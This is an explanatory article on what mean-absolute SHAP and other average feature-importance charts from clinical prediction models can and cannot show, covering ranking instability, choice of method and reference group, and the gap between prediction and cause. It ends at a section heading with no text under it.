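# Average feature-importance patterns from clinical prediction models, and whether they can guide bedside decisions

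## What does an average feature-importance chart show?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of having a diagnosis now or reaching some later outcome, such as death within 28 days. Its inputs, called features, are mostly things already in the hospital record, such as age, blood lactate, past diagnoses and drugs already given. Papers that present these models report how well the predictions matched what happened, and many also include a chart that ranks the features by how much they mattered to the model, averaged over all patients. The chart is often the easiest part of the paper to read. A clinician with no interest in the algorithm can see lactate near the top and wonder whether to do something about it.

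Yang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *An interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of Escherichia coli infection*. They trained eight kinds of model on the same 28 features from the records of 52,554 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital, of whom 4,157 (7.9%) had an *E. coli* infection. The best model had an AUROC of 0.745. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top features in the model's ranking were sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and blood potassium.

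These rankings usually come in one of two forms. A bar chart has one bar per feature, with the longest at the top. A "beeswarm" has one row per feature and one dot per patient on every row. The dot's horizontal position shows how much that feature moved that patient's prediction, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for the feature was high or low. Dots pile up where many patients share a position. In *Development and explainability of a machine learning prediction model*, a study of men who had surgery for an enlarged prostate, the bar chart's key uses the usual wording. Bar length is the "mean absolute SHAP value", and a longer bar means more influence on the model output. The words "model output" are important because they mean that the chart measures a feature's influence on the model's prediction.

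### How SHAP divides up one prediction

An attribution is a number for how far one feature moved one prediction away from a baseline. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the method most clinical papers use to compute attributions, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it. The baseline is the model's average prediction over some reference group, which is the best guess about a patient of whom nothing is known. SHAP then gives each of the patient's $M$ features a share $\phi_i$, positive or negative, so that the shares account exactly for the distance between the baseline $\phi_0$ and the patient's prediction $f(x)$:

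$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which the average risk is 10% and one patient's predicted risk is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which accounts for the 5-point difference. A set of these contributions, or attributions, for one patient is called a local explanation. It is usually drawn as a "waterfall" chart, with bars stepping from the baseline to the prediction.

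The difficulty is deciding how much to credit to each feature. Suppose a model uses only age and lactate, and its baseline is 10%. Learning only a patient's age would move the expected prediction to 12%, learning only the lactate would move it to 16%, and learning both moves it to 20%. If age is added first, it accounts for 2 points and lactate for the remaining 8. If lactate is added first, it accounts for 6 points and age for 4. Neither order is more justified, so SHAP averages them and credits age with 3 points and lactate with 7, which must add up to the 10-point rise from the baseline.

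With more features there are more orders to average over. The general rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the patient's values for the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in expected prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula averages the feature's contribution for this one patient over every order in which the features could be added. It does not yet average over patients.

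Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model is changed so that the feature contributes more. These conditions are reasonable and explain much of the method's popularity, but they cover only how a prediction is divided, not whether it was right or what happened to the patient.

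How the numbers are calculated affects how to read them. The 28 features in the *E. coli* model form more than 268 million subsets, so for most kinds of model, software samples the subsets instead of adding them all up. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced an exact shortcut for models made of decision trees. The common approximation also fills in a feature that is "not yet known" with values from other patients, as if the features were independent of each other.

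The other detail is the baseline, which comes from the reference data and may be far from the risk on any real ward. Yang and colleagues discarded uninfected patients from their training set until the two groups were balanced. A baseline computed on that set would be near 50%, although 7.9% of the patients in the full data had the infection. For one patient in a heart-disease data set, Padmanabhan and colleagues report attributions that sum to −0.1915 on the probability scale, which they describe as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct, since a fall of 19 percentage points from a baseline near 53% is a relative fall of 36%, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the patient's risk. Some charts use log-odds instead of probabilities, and on those a bar of length 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

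### From single patients to a ranking

To get from local explanations to the chart, the analyst computes the attributions for every patient, drops the plus and minus signs, and takes the mean for each feature. This is average importance, or global importance:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\phi_i^{(k)}\right|$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for patient $k$, and $n$ is the number of patients. Dropping the signs is necessary, because otherwise a feature that pushes half the patients up and the other half down would average out to nothing.

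A hypothetical model makes predictions for four patients from a baseline of 20%. Only age and one rare condition change the predictions, and the attributions are in percentage points.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +4 | −4 | +4 | −4 | 4 |
| Rare condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 3 |
| Predicted risk | 24% | 16% | 24% | 28% | |

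Age ranks first, at 4 against 3. Yet patient 4 has the highest predicted risk of the four, and the rare condition accounts for all of the increase. Age, the feature at the top of the chart, lowers this patient's risk. (The zeros for the other three assume a much larger reference group in which hardly anyone has the condition, so that not having it is the normal state and moves nothing.)

When a feature affects predictions only for patients who have it, its average importance is the size of its effect multiplied by the share of patients who have it, here 12 × ¼. The condition would have to be present in more than a third of patients to overtake age. If it occurred in one patient in a hundred, its average would be 0.12 points and it would probably drop off the printed chart, while still adding 12 points for each person who had it. The ranking also depends on the type of average. If the analyst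 had squared the attributions, averaged them and taken the square root, age would score 4 and the condition 6, reversing their order. The Shapley theorem determines how to split one prediction among the features but not how to combine the results across patients, so using the mean absolute value is a convention.

The same pattern appears in real data. Lundberg and colleagues built a model of death over twenty years of follow-up from 79 measurements on 14,407 Americans, and printed the bar chart and the beeswarm side by side. In the beeswarm, many laboratory tests had long tails to the right. Most people clustered near zero, but a few had values so far out of range that the test dominated their prediction. These tests had short bars in the bar chart. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that a feature of low global importance can be extremely important for particular people. They also noticed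 that the rare large effects always raised predicted risk, and interpreted this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

A short bar does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, examined the common practice of deleting features with small averages. The problem arises because SHAP fills in unknown values with values from other patients. This produces combinations that no real patient has, such as a pregnant 85-year-old, and the model's behaviour on these invented patients affects the attributions. A function can be built so that this behaviour masks its dependence on a feature. Bhattacharjee proved that if each column of the data is shuffled separately before the averages are computed, a small average does justify dropping the feature. Few clinical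 models are likely to mask a feature this way by accident, so the result matters more as a limit on what a short bar can prove than as a description of published charts.

The beeswarm avoids much of this because it keeps sign and spread. However, Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the dots of a small but clinically important group can disappear under those of the majority, and that the colours show raw values without context, even though a "high" cholesterol may be a good result for a patient on a statin. Interactions, where the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another, are also hard to see because SHAP includes them in the ordinary shares of the features involved. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. On a beeswarm, those people are dots at different distances along the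 blood-pressure row, and the chart doesn't show that age is the reason.

### Two other averages

Permutation importance starts from the model's accuracy. The analyst shuffles one column, say lactate, so that every patient receives somebody else's lactate while the other values stay in place, and then measures how much worse the predictions become. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

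$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}$$

Loss measures prediction error. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles without the feature's information, and a ratio of 1 means it stays the same. The ratio can fall below 1, for example when a model treats a feature as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it, so replacing the real values with noise reduces the error. Fisher and colleagues prefer the name "model reliance" to "importance" because the ratio describes how one model gets its accuracy.

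Permutation importance is calculated using patients' actual outcomes, whereas ordinary SHAP values use only the model's predictions. If the model has overfitted a feature, meaning that it picked up noise in the training data, that feature may therefore have a long SHAP bar but a permutation importance of about 1 in new patients. Permutation importance shows little beyond the size of a feature's contribution. It doesn't show the direction of the effect, how the effect varies across patients, or which other features were involved. Rare conditions tend to score low here too. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, shuffling that column alters at most about two records in a hundred, so the overall error hardly changes.

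A partial dependence plot does show direction. To draw one for age, the analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves all their other values alone, and averages the model's predictions; then does the same for 50, 60 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. It answers the question of what the model would predict on average if everyone had this value. The cost is again in the averaging, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed with simulated data. They generated 1,000 cases from

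$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0} + \text{noise}$$

with each $X$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. When $X_3$ is negative, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$. When $X_3$ is zero or more, $Y$ rises by 5. Half the cases are of each kind, so the two slopes cancel, and the partial dependence plot of the model they fitted was close to flat. Anyone who read it alone would have concluded that $X_2$ did not matter. Goldstein and colleagues' answer was to draw one curve per case, which they called individual conditional expectation curves, and the two opposite slopes then became plain.

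For the same formula, the mean absolute SHAP value is 1.25 for $X_2$, 1.25 for $X_3$ and 0.1 for $X_1$. The bar chart would correctly rank $X_2$ and $X_3$ joint first, but it would not show that raising $X_2$ helps half the cases and harms the other half. A reader would see no effect of $X_2$ in the partial dependence plot and a large effect of unknown direction in the bar chart, so neither would be safe to act on if $X_2$ were the dose of a drug. The partial dependence plot is also less reliable when features are correlated, because setting everyone's age to 40 creates impossible patients, a problem SHAP shares.

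### How common the charts are, and what people use them for

These charts are close to standard in intensive care. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Of these, 64 used some method of explanation, most often SHAP, while only 38 reported calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The explanations were usually global rankings computed after the model was finished, and the most common features (age, lactate, signs of organ failure, drugs that raise blood pressure) were clinically plausible. Few studies tied the explanations to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or a change in what clinicians did.

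Results differed in surgery, where Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, found explanation methods in 56 of 190 studies (29.5%). Of those 56, 26 used SHAP, 3 used permutation or a similar disturbance of the inputs, and 10 used regression coefficients. Another 16 used impurity-based importance, which adds up how much each feature helped a tree model sort patients into purer groups. Search dates probably explain part of the gap between the two reviews. Dong and colleagues searched from 2013 to June 2023, which includes several years before SHAP existed, while the sepsis review ran to April 2026. Dates do not explain everything, however. Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, searched until October 2025 and found explanation methods in only 22 of 65 studies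 of diet, exercise, sleep and stress, and 21 of those 22 used SHAP.

People use the charts in three ways. The bar for sedative use, one of the top five features in the *E. coli* model, can illustrate all three.

Someone checking the model would ask whether it makes sense for its predictions to rely on sedative records, or whether these records are a proxy for something else, such as how sick the patient already was. The chart is direct evidence for this check because it describes the model.

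Someone studying the disease would ask whether sedated patients actually get more *E. coli* infections, and why. Lundberg and colleagues used a model to study a disease in this way. In their kidney-disease model, high white-cell counts increased the risk associated with high blood urea nitrogen, which they offered as support for the idea that inflammation speeds the loss of kidney function. That seems fair as a lead for further research, but its strength depends on whether another method or another group of patients would give the same ranking, which is far from assured.

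Someone deciding whether to cut a patient's sedation, take cultures early or start an antibiotic needs to know what difference the action would make to that patient, but no step in computing the chart involved an action. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, which uses the *E. coli* study as its worked example, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) warn that SHAP values measure contributions to predictions and are not evidence that a feature causes the outcome. Padmanabhan and colleagues' guide to choosing a method matches methods to questions about which variables matter most to the predictions, why one patient received a given prediction, and how predicted risk changes with one variable, but it does not include the question of which treatment would help.

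The dispute is over this last use, at the bedside. In sepsis, the decisions Mazza and colleagues list include whether to intensify monitoring, call a senior doctor, change organ support or reconsider the goals of care.

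## Would another method or another group of patients give the same ranking?

A feature ranking may change if the analyst uses another attribution method, refits the model from a different random start, picks another model that predicts equally well, or uses patients from another hospital. A chart made from one model with one method doesn't show which features would keep their rank.

### Correlated features share credit or swap it

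Hospital records contain many pairs of features that carry almost the same information, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, or blood urea and creatinine. A model can predict about equally well with either feature in a pair, so small random differences in training determine which one it uses more.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often feature rankings change when a model is retrained, using a public data set of 569 breast tumours with 30 features each. They trained 50 gradient-boosting models (which add up many small decision trees) with different random seeds and compared the SHAP rankings two at a time. Two measures of tumour-cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons, about as often as if their order were random. Of the 435 possible pairs of features,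 162 (37%) swapped in more than 10% of comparisons. Some of this came from the test patients, who also changed with the seed. When the test patients stayed the same, 102 pairs (23%) still swapped that often.

The pairs of features that change order most easily are those that are both correlated and close in importance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but they swapped in only 2% of comparisons because one of them was clearly more important in the models.

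Caraker and colleagues give a short, computer-checked proof that a better algorithm won't remove the problem. Suppose features X and Y are interchangeable, so that some training runs produce a model that relies more on X and others produce one that relies more on Y. A ranking that describes each model faithfully puts X first in some runs and Y first in others, so it is unstable. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is wrong about some of the models. The only other option is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

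Caraker and colleagues recommend the tie, which they reach by averaging the importances over many retrained models. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models brought the swapping below 1%. In the tumour data, averages over 25 models still ranked perimeter and area differently 30% of the time. Averages over 50 always gave the same order, but there were only 50 models to draw on, so they were probably all the same average. The final order is probably not worth that much computing, since a single bar for "size of the cell nuclei" would tell a clinician as much. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports grouping with a proof that attributions to single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed.

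### What the model assumes about values it has not "seen"

SHAP fills in values for "not yet known" features by drawing them from a reference distribution. Interventional SHAP, the common version, draws them from the whole reference group and ignores the values already known. Conditional SHAP draws them from people who resemble the patient on the known values. If the patient has a large waist, conditional SHAP will tend to fill in a high body mass index, while interventional SHAP may fill in a thin person's.

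In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice of SHAP method can change which features appear important. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US national health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The data also included body mass index, but the model did not use it. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance. Conditional SHAP gave it some importance and reduced the shares of importance given to the features the model did use.

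Conditional and interventional SHAP can divide credit for the same prediction differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model uses only waist size and adds 1 point of risk for each standard deviation above average. Waist size and body mass index have a correlation of 0.8, and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both. Conditional SHAP averages each feature's credit over the two orders in which the values could be learned. If body mass index comes first, it raises the expected waist size by 0.8 standard deviations, so it gets 0.8 points and waist size gets the remaining 0.2. If waist size comes first, it gets the full point and body mass index gets none. The averages are 0.6 for waist size and 0.4 for body mass index, although changing the body mass index in the record would not change the prediction. Interventional SHAP gives waist size 1 and body mass index 0.

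Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", and argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. In a loan data set, they replaced applicants' features with average values in order of their SHAP values, and the interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional order. They then used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40, because it also gave credit to informative genes that the fitted model had not used.

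This favours interventional Shapley values for auditing a clinical model and conditional ones for finding biological leads. But *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this division is not quite right. Conditional values still explain the model's output, so if the model has missed a relationship in the data, the attributions won't show it. Interventional values depend on where the patient stands in the reference group as well as on the model, which matters when a model moves between hospitals.

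*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley value on the same models, including ones that replace missing features with zeros or with averages. No definition did best on every measure. A chart axis labelled "mean absolute SHAP value" doesn't show which definition the analyst used.

### Three methods, one model

In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues ranked the features of a single model by the size of their coefficients, by permutation importance and by SHAP. The model was a logistic regression with 50 features and an AUROC of 0.78. They used Dutch general-practice records of 289,082 patients aged 60 or over, of whom 5,623 (1.9%) died within 90 days of a visit.

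| Feature | Model coefficient | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temozolomide in the past year | 13th | 4th | 11th |
| Goserelin in the past 30 days | 45th | 27th | 4th |

Both features are cancer drugs. The three top-five lists contained nine different features in total, compared with five if the methods had fully agreed. But all three methods ranked an infected corneal ulcer and a vascular disorder of the pelvis in the top two.

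Markus and colleagues were not surprised, since the methods measure different things. A coefficient is the change in the model's score for a patient who has the feature, however rare the feature is. Permutation importance depends on how many predictions get worse, which they measured by accuracy. Because only 1.9% of patients died, a model that predicts no deaths is 98.1% accurate. Shuffling one feature's values can therefore barely change accuracy, and tiny differences probably settled the ranks. They computed SHAP on a random sample of 1,000 patients. If only a few people in the sample take goserelin, its rank depends on which patients were sampled.

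*Ensemble Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Meningitis in ICU* (2025) also reports different rankings from two methods, SHAP and random forest, for its intensive care model. The SHAP ranking put narrowing of the coronary arteries first and acid reflux fourth, though neither is an obvious sign of meningitis. A reader who saw only one of the two lists could not know how much the other would have changed their impression.

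Some methods are noisier than others. In the breast-tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that 41% of feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance, including nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP. A second method is therefore a useful check on the first, but even when two methods agree, both may reflect one model's chance reliance on particular features.

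### Refitting the model

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to collect all the near-best models of a given type and report the range of a feature's importance across them.

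Feature rankings can vary widely from one fitted model to another. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports an ensemble of models fitted to resampled patients from the Framingham heart study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one of these models but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. A chart from a single model could therefore have shown blood pressure as either very important or unimportant.

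Rankings are even less stable when the sample is small and there are many features. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, split a set of cancer gene data into training and test patients three times. All three models classified the test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed, so perfect accuracy did not indicate whether the ranking would hold. They also simulated 600 patients with 1,000 features, of which ten truly differed between the two classes. A single SHAP run put four of the ten in its top ten and gave the strongest one a score of zero. They then refitted the model on ten resampled versions of the data and scored each feature by how often, how strongly and how consistently it contributed. This put eight of the ten true features in the top ten, with the strongest in second place.

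The attribution step also adds noise when the software samples instead of computing exactly, though usually less than refitting the model does. Caraker and colleagues recomputed SHAP 20 times for one neural network, using a different random background sample of 50 each time, and found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated SHAP runs on single predictions. With one type of model, the top feature stayed first about 96% of the time in a diabetes data set, but only 70% of the time in a set of loan records where the top features were similar in importance.

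Other studies report stable rankings, and some of them are convincing. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* compares the order of the top five features across five cross-validation folds in two diabetes data sets. It reports agreement of 0.92 and 0.88, where 1 means identical order. Glucose and body mass index ranked in the top two every time. Such agreement is expected when a few features are much stronger than the rest. However, this is a mild test, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three-quarters of their patients.

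The stability check in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* looks stricter, but it may not have included refitting the model, which is the larger source of variation. The analysts drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 children and called a feature stable if it was in the top ten in at least 90% of them, with limited variation in size and a consistent direction. All five leading features passed easily. However, the paper lists only drawing a sample and computing SHAP values for the best model, and doesn't mention refitting it. If the model stayed the same throughout, the check measured only how the average changed with the choice of children.

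Other papers describe stronger agreement between rankings than their numbers support. Most of these comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

- For glucose prediction, the rankings in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* had average correlations between folds of 0.49 to 0.68 across six types of model, described there as "reasonable stability". A correlation of 0.5 means roughly that two features picked at random keep their order two times in three, and chance alone would give one in two.
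- In *Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy*, correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between SHAP and other ways of ranking count as support for stability. They could as easily count against it.
- Three tree-based algorithms in *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* agreed on the top three features, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 over the whole ranking. That is good agreement, but all three learned from the same patients.

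A high correlation over the whole ranking can also mislead, because agreement about features that hardly matter raises it. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) shows this clearly in freight transport. Averaged rankings from different models had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 over 47 features, mostly because every model ranked most of the features as unimportant. The models still differed substantially on which features mattered most. When the analysts retrained a neural network with a new seed, typically only two or three of its top five features stayed the same. Since clinicians look at the top of the chart, the overlap between top-five lists is more useful than the correlation over the whole ranking.

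### Another hospital

A ranking can change at a new hospital even if the model stays the same. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give the example of a model that adds a cholesterol score and a blood-sugar score with equal weight. For a patient who scores zero on both, interventional SHAP assigns −0.5 to cholesterol and −1.5 to blood sugar, only because the average patient's blood-sugar score is further from zero.

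The same arithmetic can change the order of the bar chart from one group of patients to another. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean, so its average importance is the size of the coefficient times the average distance. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points of risk per year of age and 2 points per unit of lactate. In a general intensive care unit, patients are on average 15 years from the mean age and 1.5 units from the mean lactate, so age scores 7.5 and lactate scores 3. In a unit for older people, patients are on average only 4 years from the mean age, so age scores 2. If nothing else has changed, lactate still scores 3 and now ranks first, although each year of age adds as much risk as before.

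Direct comparisons between hospitals are rare. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, a study of injections for jaw-muscle pain, repeated its SHAP analysis on 639 patients from other hospitals and private practices. How far patients could open their mouths before treatment still ranked first in both models. The effect of scores on an oral health questionnaire varied more than at the original site, and the pain score became more prominent. At the new sites, the questionnaire ranked fourth in one model and second in the other. These results are encouraging for the top feature, but they don't show how a model trained from scratch at one of the new hospitals would rank the features, because refitting would add variation to the difference in patients.

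### What a value near zero means

A well-known study of cancer trials shows the risk of assuming, as readers often do, that a feature at the bottom of a chart is irrelevant. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), a team from Stanford and the drug company Genentech wanted to know which eligibility rules for lung-cancer trials were unnecessary. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, used the records of 61,094 patients with advanced disease to re-create trials under different rules. For each set of rules, it calculated a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of untreated patients. A lower ratio favors the drug.

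The Stanford team used Shapley values to divide the hazard ratio among the rules. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a rule's value is its average contribution to the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other rules. The team concluded that rules with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote that sentence in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* as an example of an inference that Shapley values do not support.

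Averaging over combinations is the weak point. Take two invented rules, A and B, with these hazard ratios:

| Rules in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.76 |
| B only | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.82 |

Adding rule A first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.04, and adding it after rule B raises it by 0.04, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both rules would lower the hazard ratio from 0.82 to 0.78.

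Bilodeau and colleagues go further and say that conclusions drawn this way are not guaranteed to be more reliable than random guessing. That seems too strong for this case, because their theorem is about features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas an eligibility rule is either on or off. The Stanford team also went beyond Shapley values and re-created the trials under the relaxed rules, which more than doubled the number of eligible patients. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. Within the limits of what old records can show, this is direct evidence for the relaxed set of rules as a whole. Testing the claim that a particular rule had no effect would require dropping that rule and running the comparison again.

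A short bar usually means that the model's predictions did not change much with that feature, in those patients, given the other features in the model. It can also mean that the importance went to a correlated feature, that few patients had the condition, or that contributions cancelled, as they do for rule A. Taking absolute values before averaging over patients does not prevent this cancelling, because it happens within each patient's SHAP value. A short bar is even weaker evidence about the disease, since a medically important feature may add nothing to the other 27 in the model.

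### The formal case against SHAP, and the replies

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang made the best-known case against SHAP in *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Their main example is a small decision tree that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. It always predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from rural homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, only honours status matters, because changing the other two features can't alter the prediction. SHAP nevertheless assigns 0 to honours status, −0.5 to science and about +0.08 to the urban home.

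The cause is cancelling, as with rule A. The average prediction over all twelve possible students is about 1.42. Learning first that the student has honours lowers it to 1. Learning first that the student does science lowers it to 0.5, and learning honours status then raises it to 1. The fall and the rise due to honours status nearly cancel. If the predictions of 4 and 7 for the arts students become 2 and 3, honours status ranks first, although nothing about this student or the student's prediction has changed. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the foundations of SHAP scores need revising and that their use in high-risk settings should cause concern.

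Bilodeau and colleagues make a broader argument about every method, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline and which treats each feature separately when the model does. They argue that for sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods cannot in general tell a user how the prediction would change if one feature moved a little, for example whether it would rise or fall. SHAP depends on the model's behaviour for reference patients who may be very unlike the patient in question. One can therefore leave the model unchanged near this patient, alter it far away, and produce any attribution one likes. As a result, two models that respond in opposite ways to a change in a feature can give it the same SHAP value.

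This is a worst-case result, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets. Using SHAP to tell whether raising a feature would raise the prediction was about as accurate as random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the patient's own values did better on some of the tabular data. To find out how a model responds to a change in an input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

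Defenders mostly reply that the critics' examples show misuse of SHAP. Ter-Minassian and colleagues argue that Shapley values answer a definite question about a patient compared with a reference group, and that problems arise when the reference group does not fit the clinical question. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the application. A similar reply to the student example is that the SHAP values correctly account for why this prediction is 0.42 below average, while Marques-Silva and Huang ask a different question, whether a feature could change the answer. Their example also covers only one student. Averaged over all twelve possible students, honours status has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.47, behind field of study at 1.22 and ahead of home at 0.25, so the bar chart would not have hidden it.

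These replies justify using SHAP to describe how a prediction differs from the average. They don't help a clinician who wants to know what would happen if a patient's lactate came down, because even SHAP's defenders say it measures something else. The critics' advice to test the model directly is easy to follow and hard to dispute, but it only shows how the model's prediction would change. Linear models are an exception because the coefficient already gives that change.

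### What a careful author should report

Each source of disagreement has a practical remedy, and most of them need little more than computing time.

Resampling the patients, refitting the model each time and recording where each feature ranks gives an interval for every rank. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients who had surgery for fragility fractures, is a good example. The study fitted its models on 50 different splits of the data, computed SHAP values only for patients the model had not trained on, and recorded each feature's mean rank, the spread of its rank, and how often it appeared in the top five. Xiang and colleagues' simulation suggests that even ten refits are much better than one.

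Analysts should present correlated features as a group and warn readers about the order within it. Caraker and colleagues suggest wording that names the group, gives the rate at which its members swap places, and calls them "interchangeable contributors". Analysts should also state which version of SHAP they used and who was in the reference group.

The ranking is worth repeating with a second method and a second type of model, and the paper should report the overlap between the top-five lists as well as the correlation over all the features. If the lists disagree, the paper should print both. Resampling patients from one hospital can't show whether the ranking would hold at another, so authors with data from several sites should compute it at each one, ideally with both the original model and one refitted there.

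For Yang and colleagues' *E. coli* chart, reporting how the rankings varied across refits would show whether sedative use was in the top five in 95% of refits or in 40%, and whether sepsis had swapped ranks with another marker of severe illness.

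## Does a high-ranked factor cause the outcome?

If sedative use stayed among the top five factors in the *E. coli* model through hundreds of refits, with every attribution method and at every hospital, that would be good evidence that it helps predict infection. Sedation might cause some of the infections. Or doctors might mostly sedate patients who already have a breathing tube, a urinary catheter and a long stay ahead of them, and those things might cause the infections. Sedation's importance score could be equally high in both cases.

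### Prediction does not need causes

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes three purposes for a statistical model. A descriptive model summarises the patterns in a data set, a predictive model estimates outcomes for new cases, and an explanatory model tests a theory about causes. "Explain" has a stronger meaning here than in "explainable AI", where it usually means showing how a model reached its output.

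Shmueli's main point is that the best model for one purpose may be a poor one for another. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

A prediction model's expected squared error comes from noise in the outcome that no model can remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from estimating it on a limited sample. Someone testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants the smallest total error and will accept a false model if its estimates vary less from sample to sample. For example, suppose a study has 100 patients, an outcome whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a real cause that shifts the outcome by only 0.05 for each standard deviation. Leaving the cause out adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error, but estimating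 its coefficient from 100 patients adds about 0.01, so the model predicts better without it.

A feature can rank high without causing the outcome. Training adjusts a model until its predictions are close to the recorded outcomes, and any feature associated with the outcome can help with that, whether it is a cause, a consequence or neither. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, apply Shmueli's scheme to SHAP and similar methods and conclude that their output is descriptive. A SHAP chart describes the model and, indirectly, the patients it was trained on.

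### A simulation with known causes

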